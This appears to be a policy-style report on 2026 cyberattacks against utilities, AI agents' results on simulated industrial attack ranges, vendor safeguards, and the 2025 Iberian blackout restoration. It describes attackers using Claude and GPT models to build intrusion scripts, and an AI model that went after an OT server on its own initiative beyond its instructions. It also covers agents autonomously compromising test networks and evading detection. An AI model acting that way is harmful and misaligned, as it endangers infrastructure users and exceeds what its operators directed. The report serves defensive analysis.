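On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a joint warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat* (2026). They wrote that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers in the United States. Energy was among the six sectors the attackers targeted most.

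The agencies judged that AI was "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts and was helping attackers adapt when defenders responded. They gave no figures for either effect and did not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts, so outsiders can't check the judgement. However, the agencies have intelligence that private researchers lack, and their judgement is the most direct official evidence that real attackers have used AI against the energy sector.

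The agencies described reconnaissance and capability development, the early stages of an attack. The attackers looked for poorly protected controllers and tested and refined their scripts. They had also read and changed data on controllers, possibly as a test. The agencies thought the attackers were probably preparing to cause disruption later, but named no attacker and reported no outage. They listed equipment damage and long downtime as possible consequences of such access, but gave no example of either.

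Attackers were already doing this kind of preparation without any reported help from AI. Dragos' *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* describes a group that spent four months of 2025 scanning internet-connected industrial devices across the United States. Dragos also found another group inside the network of an American electric utility. The August warning is therefore evidence that attackers have begun using AI for this preparation, but it does not show whether AI got them further than they would have gotten without it.

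### A Mexican water utility

The evidence from Mexico is much more detailed because researchers obtained the attacker's files. In February 2026 Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from intrusions into Mexican government organisations. Dragos helped analyse the part about Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, and published its findings in *AI in the Breach*. The same attacker had broken into 11 government organisations, according to a second Dragos publication, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*.

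The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to help plan the intrusion and to write, test and revise the attack programs, one of which ran to 17,000 lines. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and organise the results in Spanish. Dragos estimated that, with AI, programming work that would normally take days or weeks took hours.

The attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026 with no apparent interest in industrial equipment. While surveying the network on the attacker's instructions, Claude identified a server that linked the office systems to operational technology (OT). It rated the server as an important target and began looking for a way in, although nobody had told it to look for industrial systems. The login attempts failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls and reported no interruption to the water supply.

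Dragos could not match the attacker to any group it tracks, and saw no sign that the attacker knew much about industrial control. This apparent lack of expertise is the main reason the case matters for electric grids. Dragos points out that many more hackers can break into an office network than can attack OT. AI could lead some of them to equipment they would otherwise have ignored.

After finding the equipment, an attacker must still gain access to it and learn to operate it. Before the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, hackers who had already reached the control systems needed another 14 months to learn how to operate them. In Mexico, the AI model found the connection to OT within hours, but the attacker never got through it, so the case doesn't show how much AI would shorten those 14 months.

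Dragos concludes that preventive measures are no longer enough and that companies also need to monitor their OT networks. In this case a preventive measure, the login, appears to have worked, and Dragos sells the monitoring it recommends. Despite that commercial interest, the company wrote that current AI models gave attackers no new capabilities specific to OT, and that it had not seen real attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. This assessment may already be out of date. The case became public in early May 2026, according to the OECD's incident entry, *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), and AI models have improved since then.

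### American water systems in July and August

The attacks on American water systems did more harm than either AI case. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI between 27 and 30 July 2026 (FBI and EPA, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers*, 2026). Programmable logic controllers are a common type of industrial controller. More than 30 of the targeted systems were in Minnesota (Associated Press, *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers*, 2026).

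The counts rose over the following weeks. CISA said that hackers had targeted more than 100 internet-connected water systems in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. *100+ Internet-Exposed Water Systems Faced Cyberattacks Last Month* (Alger, 2026) reported that the attacks affected at least 12 states without significant disruption. The count covers all targeted systems, many of which may have kept working normally.

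The attackers locked operators out of their controllers. Some utilities could no longer monitor their equipment, and some could no longer control it. The FBI and EPA received reports of flooding and of lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", but none of the three agencies published how long any utility took to recover.

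The severity of the attacks depended partly on whether staff could run the equipment by hand, as it had in Ukraine in 2015. Water companies can supply customers from tanks for a while after the pumps stop, whereas a grid has almost no such reserve.

The FBI and EPA also advised utilities to check that a backup was clean before loading it, because at least one organisation had found altered controller programs at several sites. Staff at the smaller Polish heat and power plant had used backups to restart their turbine without knowing that they were under attack. Checking the backups first would have slowed that recovery but reduced the risk of reinstalling a program the attackers had changed.

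Another warning was that when a contractor sets up many customers' equipment in similar ways, an attack that works on one customer can work on others. The Polish wind and solar farms had the same problem.

Investigators had not publicly attributed the Minnesota attacks to anyone by the end of July, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University. By December, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) had attributed earlier attacks on US water utilities to CyberAv3ngers, a group with ties to Iran.

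Neither CISA's bulletin nor the FBI and EPA's alert mentions AI. The link to AI came mainly from the August advisory. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* described the advisory as concerning a device that had "played a key role" in the water attacks. Industrial controllers in general did play that role, but the advisory was about one manufacturer's controllers, and as of 30 July the FBI had seen the lockouts only on another's. The same attackers may have attacked both manufacturers' controllers, but the advisory is not evidence that they used AI in July.

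### A British power plant offline for four days

A cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days in July, around the time of the American water attacks. The Telegraph first reported the attack on 22 August and blamed hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime, according to *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026). The British government confirmed the incident two days later. It declined to identify the plant and had not formally blamed anyone.

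No customers are known to have lost power. A government spokesperson said there had never been a risk to the wider energy system. The Financial Times described the site as a peaker plant, which runs for short periods when demand is high. Many of Britain's peaker plants run only a few hours a week.

The UK plant was unavailable for four days, much longer than the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 lasted, but other plants kept customers supplied. The delay could have come from damaged equipment, a slow search for malicious software or caution. An owner whose plant seldom runs also has less reason to hurry. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) quotes James Griffiths, a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ, as saying that four days might be quite a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack.

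Similar incidents may have gone unreported. Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security company Huntress warned that small energy companies might fall below the threshold for mandatory reporting. If so, officials would underestimate how often hackers break into them (Muncaster, 2026, *Wake-Up Call for CNI After Iranian Attack Shuts Down UK Power Plant*). The UK plant's shutdown in July became public only because journalists found out about it a month later.

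There is no public evidence that AI played a part. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios that he had medium confidence in a link between the British and American attackers. He also said that key facts about the British attack were still unknown, including which devices the hackers had accessed. Even if Mueller is right about the link, it shows only who may have been responsible, not how they carried out the attacks.

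### The Iranian campaign against water and energy companies

The FBI, CISA and five other US agencies had been warning about Iranian attacks since April, in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). They reported that a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting controllers in the water and energy sectors and at government facilities since at least March, probably in response to Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel. In a few cases, the attacks disrupted operations and caused financial losses.

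The agencies compared this activity to an earlier campaign by CyberAv3ngers, a group they tie to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. That campaign began in November 2023 and compromised at least 75 devices, so the group was attacking industrial controllers well before the AI cases of 2026.

In July 2026, the agencies updated their warning to say that the attackers had disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could have become unsafe without anyone noticing. The attackers had also changed the data on operators' screens. On a grid, this tampering would make recovery harder because more equipment could break and operators could not trust their readings.

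On 30 November 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting*. The report describes a sustained campaign by the CyberAv3ngers group against water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain, in which the group moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls. The report's summary does not mention a blackout, and the "energy organisations" may not include electric utilities.

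Geller presented this on 4 December as a new campaign, but it overlaps with what was already known. The researchers' account of the tampering with safety functions relied partly on CISA's reporting, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), so it is not fully independent of CISA's account.

Unit 42's summary does not mention AI either. It attributes the attacks to the controllers being reachable from the internet. IntelFusions reports that the group spent 18 months building up a set of rented servers and needed no custom malware. Preparation for the 2015 blackout in Ukraine took a similar 19 months, but the comparison is loose because renting servers is different from learning how a grid works. Still, nothing in the published timeline suggests that AI had suddenly made the group faster.

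### What AI changed and what it did not

Security specialists broadly agree that AI reduces the time and expertise needed to attack industrial devices. Mueller told Axios that attackers once had to get hold of a device or work through its technical manuals before they could attack it successfully. Diana Kelley of the security company Noma Security said that AI also lowers the cost. Both work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, but the Mexican files partly support them, since they show that the AI model recognised industrial equipment the attacker knew little about.

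The attackers described in the August advisory looked for old weaknesses. They sought controllers that were exposed to the internet, ran outdated software or lacked proper passwords. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Axios that AI gives attackers "more speed and reach" but that utilities have struggled for years with exposed and unpatched equipment. Some of this equipment is hard to fix because utilities can't simply switch it off.

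The agencies recommend familiar measures, such as taking controllers off the public internet, setting strong passwords, keeping clean backups and practising manual operation. These work whether a person or an AI model wrote the attack script. But progress has been slow. During the Biden administration the EPA tried to require water utilities to take basic security measures, then withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

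Electric utilities often have to wait for planned maintenance before they can update equipment. In 2025, the median time from the disclosure of a vulnerability to the public release of an exploit was 24 days, according to Dragos. If AI shortens that time, more utilities will still be waiting to update their equipment when the first attacks begin.

A script working through many devices may stand out against the regular traffic of a control network. The five agencies advised operators to look for activity outside normal hours and for connection patterns that suggest automation. If someone is watching the network, an attacker who relies on AI for speed might be easier to notice than one who works slowly.

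It is harder to tell whether AI was involved in the attacks that caused physical disruption. A water utility that finds its passwords changed has little way of knowing whether the intruder used an AI model. AI use became clear in the Mexican case because researchers recovered the attacker's files, which victims seldom see. The lack of evidence of AI use at the water systems and the British plant is therefore only weak evidence that the attackers did not use it. AI is not needed to explain the water attacks, though, because locking operators out of exposed controllers is simple compared with operating a grid, and CyberAv3ngers had disrupted similar equipment in 2023.

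If AI mainly helps attackers reach more sites, outages could still last longer, because the same crews would have more to restore by hand than in Ukraine in 2015. None of the attacks of 2026 tested this on a grid, because the British system could do without the only power plant known to have shut down.

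## AI agents tested on simulated industrial networks

Investigators can seldom tell how much AI helped a real attacker, because they rarely recover the attacker's files. Laboratory tests avoid this problem because the testers choose the model and record everything it does. Much of the public evidence on industrial systems comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI agents on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In May 2026 AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. No other model that AISI tested had completed it by late July.

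### How AISI runs the tests

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company's office network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the attack on it takes seven steps.

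AISI starts the agent inside the network and gives it an objective, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment. The agent works alone until it reaches the objective or has used 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. AISI usually gives recent models ten attempts each. It reports how many attempts reached the objective and how many steps the model completed on average.

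Each step depends on the one before it, so the test can't establish whether a model that gets stuck early could have completed the later steps. This matters on Cooling Tower, where part of the route runs through ordinary office systems.

### Results in 2026

| Model | Results published | The Last Ones (office network) | Cooling Tower (industrial system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
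| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 8 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

The first version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was also the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on the office sections, so the failure does not necessarily show that it lacks industrial skill, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not complete Cooling Tower either, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

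AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges. Anthropic had improved the model without renaming it, so utilities cannot judge the threat by counting product launches.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes AISI's July findings. In its best attempts on Cooling Tower, Opus 5 captured three of five flags, hidden markers that prove an agent has reached a certain point. It is unclear how the five flags correspond to the seven steps. On average, Opus 5 got further than Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, but not as far as Mythos Preview.

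Progress on the industrial range has therefore been uneven. Opus 5 did better than Mythos Preview on the office network, so it should have done at least as well on Cooling Tower if office skills were the only obstacle there. Perhaps the industrial part requires something that Mythos Preview is better at. The difference could also be partly chance. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and a model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would fail all ten attempts about 35 per cent of the time. AISI drew "no strong conclusion" about Opus 5's ability to attack operational technology (OT) by itself.

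The July results probably understate what the best models can now do on Cooling Tower, because stronger models have appeared since. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Both models beat their predecessors on most general hacking tests, but the cyber tests published with these models did not include an industrial range.

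### What the ranges leave out

A completed run on Cooling Tower shows that an agent can sometimes get through a small, weakly protected industrial network without human help. Causing a blackout would be much harder, because the simulated networks leave out most of the obstacles a real attacker would face.

The agent starts inside the network, whereas a real attacker must first choose a target and break in. AISI also builds in weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, so there is always a route to the objective. A real utility may not have one. In Mexico, the attacker who used Claude got into a water utility's office network but could not log in to the server that led to the controls.

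Nobody defends the ranges either. AISI records the alarms that an agent sets off, but no one acts on them. A failed attempt costs only the computing time, about $85 for a full run with Opus 4.6. Against a real utility, a failed attempt might alert the staff, who could then block the next one. A success rate of three in ten would be much less useful to an attacker who gets only one or two tries. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders.

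AISI has a newer range called Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but adds basic protection, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed it by July, though Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23. The added protection apparently makes the attack harder but doesn't stop the models early on. Nobody is watching the network yet, so the range still doesn't test how well an agent would do once someone started to respond.

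Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. One of its test suites consists of long attack scenarios with simulated employees and monitoring that reacts to the intruder. Astra's average success rate on these was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On separate tests of evading detection, Astra's rate was 52 per cent, compared with 51 for Sol. Astra failed to break into any fully hardened target. If models are improving faster at intrusion than at hiding, monitoring will become more valuable to utilities, especially on control networks, where regular traffic makes an intruder easier to spot. This is only a reasonable guess, because Irregular did not test evasion on a control network.

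Real utilities also have more varied equipment than one simulated system can represent, with controllers from different manufacturers and decades and settings that differ from site to site. Before the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, hackers were inside the power companies' networks for at least six months, which gave them time to learn how the control systems worked. AI may well shorten that time, but results from one small simulated network can't show by how much.

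A grid also has physical defences that Cooling Tower lacks, such as protection systems and other power plants that make up for lost supply. The hackers who attacked Poland reached more than 30 energy sites without cutting off power to any customers. A large blackout would probably require disrupting many sites at about the same time, which neither range tests. The runs also don't measure how long the power would stay off, because each one ends when the agent reaches its objective.

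In other ways, results from the ranges understate what attackers could do. AISI expects that models would do better with more tokens. The agents also work alone, whereas in a real attack a skilled hacker could take over when a model got stuck. For these reasons, the ranges are more useful for tracking progress than for predicting what would happen to a particular utility.

AISI also measures models on shorter hacking tasks and estimates how long those tasks would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded that trend. AISI does not know whether the two models mark a new, faster trend or a single jump.

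### Restrictions on the strongest models

The companies limit who can use their best hacking models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It then released its next model to a small number of trusted partners as Mythos 5 and to the public as Fable 5, which adds safeguards that block high-risk cyber work.

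Anthropic used the same arrangement for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. When Fable's safeguards flag a cyber request, the service blocks it or passes it to the older Opus 4.8. The company therefore considers Fable 5.1 about as capable as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and describes bypassing the safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level at which its rules require the strictest safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the rating to Astra's ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Irregular found that Astra failed against fully hardened targets, but OpenAI also relied on its own experts' tests, in which Astra broke into a hardened operating system.

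OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists disrupting industrial control systems and other critical infrastructure as one of three catastrophic scenarios that the safeguards are meant to prevent. According to *Path to Astra*, the company planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber abilities only to a group of testers at first, and to more defenders later.

These restrictions mainly delay misuse, because anyone can download open-weight models, run them privately and remove their safeguards. In mid-2026 the best open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as restricted models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

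If the shorter gap held for Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match its April results between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested, did only about as well on the cyber ranges as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025.

### How defenders use AI

Defenders can use the same abilities to rehearse an attack. In summer 2025, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, part of the US Energy Department, had Claude Sonnet 4 imitate attacks on a model water treatment plant that the laboratory runs for CISA. The laboratory estimated that Claude reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

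Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and it is unclear whether the three hours include the researchers' preparation. Even if the real time saving was smaller, faster rehearsals would let engineers change a defence, run the same attack again and see whether it now fails. If each attempt took several weeks, a utility could check only a handful of changes a year. The method requires a realistic copy of the plant because testing on equipment that supplies customers would be too risky. Many utilities would need help from a national laboratory or a shared test site.

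AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a summary of work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, lists three ways AI can help defenders: strengthening their systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating their response. Automating the response is riskier for a grid than for an office, because mistakenly disconnecting a working controller could cause an outage, while isolating a laptop would interrupt only one employee's work. A utility could still use AI to alert its operators to threats and leave the switching to them.

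OpenAI offers vetted defenders Daybreak Blue, a version of its models with fewer restrictions. Organisations can apply for access, which OpenAI is expanding in phases. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with Daybreak Blue completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching software flaws. It also wrote 92 per cent of the requested demonstrations that a flaw was exploitable, compared with 2.4 per cent under the normal safeguards. Such demonstrations help defenders decide which flaws to fix first, which is especially useful for a utility that can update its equipment only a few times a year.

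Some safeguards also hinder utilities. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 will look for flaws in the source code that programmers write, but not in the compiled programs that manufacturers usually deliver. Anthropic treats the two differently because attackers are more likely than defenders to search compiled programs. But a utility often has only the compiled version of its controllers' software. To check it with these models, the utility would have to apply for special access or persuade the manufacturer to do the work.

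### Why utilities patch slowly

Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until somebody fixes it. Logan Graham of Anthropic said, according to The Decoder, that companies with early access to Mythos Preview took only a few weeks to find "many thousands" of flaws they estimated to be serious. Some found twice as many as they normally find in a year. People then have to decide which flaws matter, write the fixes and check that they work. A British government pilot of AI in cyber defence ran into this problem. *When AI leaves the lab* concludes that these later stages have to fit together without overwhelming the people who do the work.

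Utilities have other reasons to delay updates. Updating a controller may mean stopping the turbine or substation it runs, so utilities often wait for planned maintenance. Engineers also need to test an update first, because a faulty one could stop the equipment. Some devices are in unstaffed substations, where a crew may have to install the update by hand. Manufacturers may no longer provide updates for old equipment.

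These delays use up much of the head start that the restrictions give defenders. If a plant updates its controllers once a year, a flaw that defenders discover using a restricted model will stay open for six months on average, even if a fix is ready at once. If attackers get a comparable model four to seven months after the defenders, the plant will have fixed only about a third to just over half of such flaws in time. The actual share is probably lower, since fixes are seldom ready at once.

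RAND warns that AI agents may be able to exploit partly patched systems, or those with an unresolved earlier incident, faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest. It observed one AI model saving time and money by using the progress a different model had already made against a system. The risk is a particular concern after a blackout, when a second attacker with AI tools might use whatever the first left behind. The Ukrainian companies attacked in 2015 could not trust their networks for months.

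### Which side gains sooner

Defenders can get the strongest models first and practise on copies of their own equipment, where they can make as many mistakes as they like. They also know how their systems fit together, which an attacker has to work out. But an attacker needs only one open route and does not have to wait for a maintenance period.

Whether attackers or defenders benefit first probably depends on the utility. A large company with its own security team can apply for restricted models and has people who can act on the results. The owner of a few wind farms or a small water system may have neither the staff nor the money. Many recent targets were operations like these, including the Polish wind and solar farms and the American water systems. Attackers are likely to benefit sooner at such sites. They may not need the strongest models, since the attackers in the August 2026 advisory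 were looking for old weaknesses.

Small owners can take controllers off the public internet or close unneeded links between their office and control networks before a patch is available, usually without stopping any machinery. AI could help them find those connections, and national laboratories or equipment manufacturers could check many sites at once. Where dozens of wind farms share a design, a weakness found at one would probably need the same repair at all of them.

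## Spain and Portugal, April 2025: restoring a national grid when little was broken

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. According to the Government of Spain (2025), more than 75 people in six teams examined Spain's grid operator, the companies' control centres and the power plants, and found no evidence that a cyber incident had caused the collapse. They did find security weaknesses that could expose some of these systems in future.

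The accident is the best recent measurement of how long a whole national grid takes to restart. The equipment was sound, the operators could trust their control systems, the weather was mild and two neighbours sent power. An attack would probably remove at least one of these advantages, so the Iberian restart time is closer to a best case than to an average.

### The collapse

The European network of grid operators, ENTSO-E, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. In its final report, published in March 2026, the panel attributed the blackout to a combination of factors rather than a single fault, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. Voltage in Spain rose too fast to control. Power plants disconnected to protect themselves, which pushed the voltage up further and disconnected more plants. Automatic systems then cut off customers to save the rest of the grid. Power Magazine's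 *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that these systems worked as designed but could not stop the collapse.

According to Bialek (2026), 55 million people lost power, including a few in France, in Europe's largest blackout since Italy's in 2003. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal lost 5,900, which was 100 per cent of the load in each country, according to Digital Substation.

### The course of the restoration

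Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, energised its first substation at 12:43 (Red Eléctrica, 2025), ten minutes after the collapse, using power from France. Power from Morocco arrived at 13:04. The first Spanish customers had electricity again at 13:07, but they used only 31 megawatts, about a thousandth of what the country had lost.

The fullest account of what customers experienced comes from e-distribución, which delivers power to 10.6 million customers on the Spanish mainland. Ortiz Noval's *Zero power on the grid. Now what?* gives the share of those customers reconnected at several points. Enlit World and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Blackout in Spain, everything OK except Galicia and 5-10% of phones* (2025) reported national figures that Red Eléctrica issued through the night. All times are Spanish local time.

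| Time | Hours since the collapse | Share restored in Spain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 1.5 | 1% of e-distribución's customers | Ortiz Noval |
| 19:37 | 7 | About 20% of national demand | Enlit World |
| About 22:00 | 9.5 | 50% of e-distribución's customers | Ortiz Noval |
| 02:00 | 13.5 | 74% of e-distribución's customers | Ortiz Noval |
| 03:01 | 14.5 | 81% of e-distribución's customers | Ortiz Noval |
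| 06:00 | 17.5 | 99.16% of national supply | Il Sole 24 Ore |
| 07:00 | 18.5 | 99.95% of national demand | Red Eléctrica |
| 11:00 | 22.5 | 99% of e-distribución's supply | Ortiz Noval |

The company's figures do not fully match the national ones. The company served Andalusia, where restoration was running late, and share of demand is a different measure from share of customers. The official Spanish inquiry also gives both 22:30 and 23:32 as the time when half of national demand was restored.

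News reports usually say that the blackout lasted 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Those figures match when operators finished restoring the transmission grids, which ENTSO-E (2025) gives as 00:22 in Portugal and around 04:00 in Spain. Customers can remain without power after the transmission grid is restored, and some in Spain still were three hours later. According to the Government of Spain's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, Spain kept its grid in a state of emergency until 14:36 on 29 April, 26 hours after the collapse, and only then counted supply as fully restored.

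If the number of reconnected customers rose steadily between the times Ortiz Noval gives, the average customer went without power for about ten hours. For all 55 million people, that is roughly 23 million person-days without power. This is more than the upper limit of 18 million for the American cold-weather outage of 2021, which affected far fewer people for much longer.

Red Eléctrica's forecast was too optimistic. At about 16:00, it estimated that restoring service would take six to ten hours (The Olive Press, 2026), which meant between 22:00 and 02:00. Half of e-distribución's customers were still without power at 22:00, and a quarter were at 02:00. Red Eléctrica made this estimate three and a half hours into the restoration, with working screens and undamaged equipment. Operators who had lost their instruments would have even less to base a forecast on, and hospitals and water companies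 plan their fuel around such forecasts.

### Whether the duration is typical

Other national blackouts without lasting damage have ended about as quickly. Those in Italy, India and Turkey lasted between four and 12 hours. A blackout cut power to most of Chile on the afternoon of 25 February 2025, and most customers had it back by the next morning. Spain's blackout, at about 18 hours, was among the longer ones in this group, though the durations may not all measure the same thing.

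Spain also restored power much faster than the British planning target of 60 per cent within 24 hours. Judging by e-distribución's customers, it passed 60 per cent after about 10 to 13 hours. The British target has to cover worse cases, including a shutdown in winter.

All of these blackouts were accidents, so they can't tell us much about an attack that takes the controls away.

### What shortened the blackout

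Spain and Portugal restarted their grids in opposite ways, so comparing them can show how much their neighbours helped. According to Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), Spain began with power from France and Morocco and then added black-start plants, while Portugal began with two of its own black-start plants and received help later.

Portugal's first attempts to restart its grid failed. One plant succeeded at 16:11, after the country had been without a working grid for more than three and a half hours, and the other succeeded at 17:26. At 18:36 a line from Spain brought in power that had come from France. Portugal then restored its whole transmission grid in under six hours, after spending the previous six getting two islands started. Restoration would have sped up somewhat anyway as the grid grew. Still, Spain had its first customers back three hours before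 Portugal had a running power station, mainly because of Spain's connection to France.

Hydroelectric plants carried out much of the remaining restoration by starting islands of working grid in several parts of Spain. Eight were running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. All of Spain's nuclear stations had outside power for their own equipment by 14:46, a little over two hours after the collapse. PJM, the American grid company, allows four hours for this step.

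Because little was broken, the larger plants could follow as soon as they had power to start with, but they came back slowly. The first thermal unit, which makes electricity from heat, joined the Spanish grid at 15:14. There were 13 by 21:20, 21 by 23:32 and 31 by 03:09. Operators reconnected customers at roughly the same pace, because they could restore only as much demand as the running plants could supply. At first they let e-distribución add 25 or 50 megawatts at a time. At 50 megawatts a step, restoring all of Spain's lost demand would have taken more than 500 steps, though the steps grew as the grid became steadier. Demand also fell during the night, which left less to restore.

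The control systems mattered at least as much. Ortiz Noval reports that e-distribución carried out around 25,500 switching operations during the recovery without an error or an accident, an average of about 19 a minute until 11:00 the next morning. The company had almost 90 technicians in its control centres and about 750 people in the field.

### What slowed it down

According to Power Magazine's summary of the final report, black-start attempts failed in six areas of Spain and in Portugal, and operators had to restore those areas from their neighbours. But the Spanish inquiry lists two of the six, Galicia and Asturias-Cantabria, among the places where hydroelectric plants did start islands. Some of the failures may therefore have been first attempts, or islands that started and then collapsed. Plants that their owners had designated for black starts still often did not work when needed,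 even with no attacker interfering. ENTSO-E's panel wants realistic tests of these plants every three years.

Islands were also fragile once started. The southern one, which depended on power from Morocco, collapsed in the early afternoon, and operators restarted it from nothing at about half past two. Ortiz Noval blames this collapse for the delay in Andalusia, where customers were among the last to get their power back. Solar and wind generation that operators could neither see nor control was one cause of the instability. When operators energised a line to serve customers, solar panels on that line could start feeding in power that the small island did not need. This was a particular problem in the first few hours because the blackout began around midday in sunny weather.

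Communication failures made the restoration harder to coordinate. The transmission operators' telephone systems kept working, but those of distribution companies and power plants failed in places. Public mobile networks were also dropping out, and 5 to 10 per cent of phones were still affected the next morning. In Andalusia, some substations lost their remote links, so e-distribución sent staff to operate them on site.

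Even a small equipment fault can take hours to repair. At 21:39, operators tried to reconnect one of the lines between Spain and Portugal, but a circuit breaker malfunctioned and took five hours to fix. The delay did little harm because other lines between the two countries were already running. A grid with many such faults at once would have had fewer ways to work around them.

### Help from neighbours during an attack

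Power from a neighbouring country would probably still be available after an attack on one national grid, because a foreign company controls its source. The rest of Europe's grid had no significant disturbance on 28 April. To cut off this help, attackers would have to disrupt several countries at once or disable the connecting lines. AI seems most likely to help attackers by making it easier to reach more targets, but the attack on Poland did not black out even one country.

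The neighbour would also have to be willing to help. Operators in France might hesitate to connect to a grid that intruders could still be manipulating. They could limit the danger by supplying a small, separate section first, as they did in 2025, and cutting it off if it became unstable. This would slow restoration, but France could still help. Countries with few or no connections to other grids cannot count on such help, so Portugal's first six hours are a better guide for them than Spain's.

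### Black-start plants and sound equipment

A hydroelectric plant needs very little to start, and staff on site may be able to run it without the central control systems, which makes it one of the more reliable ways to restore power during an attack. But the failures in Spain and Portugal suggest that a grid has few of these plants to spare even without an attack. Several can fail by accident in one afternoon, so a plan that needs all the others to work is poorly suited to a day when some are also under attack.

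Most heavy equipment would probably survive a cyberattack too, judging by the attacks in Ukraine and Poland, though these were few and their targets were small. If an attack destroyed large transformers, the Iberian restoration time would no longer apply, because operators couldn't simply restart them.

### Operating without knowing the cause

Nobody knew the cause of the blackout that evening. At seven o'clock the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said there was no conclusive information. By then Spanish operators had already begun joining the islands of restored grid together. Portugal pointed to Spain, and Spain to its connection with France, according to Offshore Technology. The Spanish government's inquiry took 49 days, and ENTSO-E's panel took almost 11 months.

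After a cyberattack, the American grid companies interviewed in 2017 might have kept their islands apart until they knew that the problem would not recur. If Spain had followed that rule strictly, it might have run as separate islands for weeks. Operators would probably take the risk of reconnecting sooner, as the Iberian ones did, because millions of people would be without power. But reconnecting would be riskier after an attack than after an accident, because an intruder still inside the network could adapt to the repairs and bring down the rejoined grid again.

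### Communications and trusted controls

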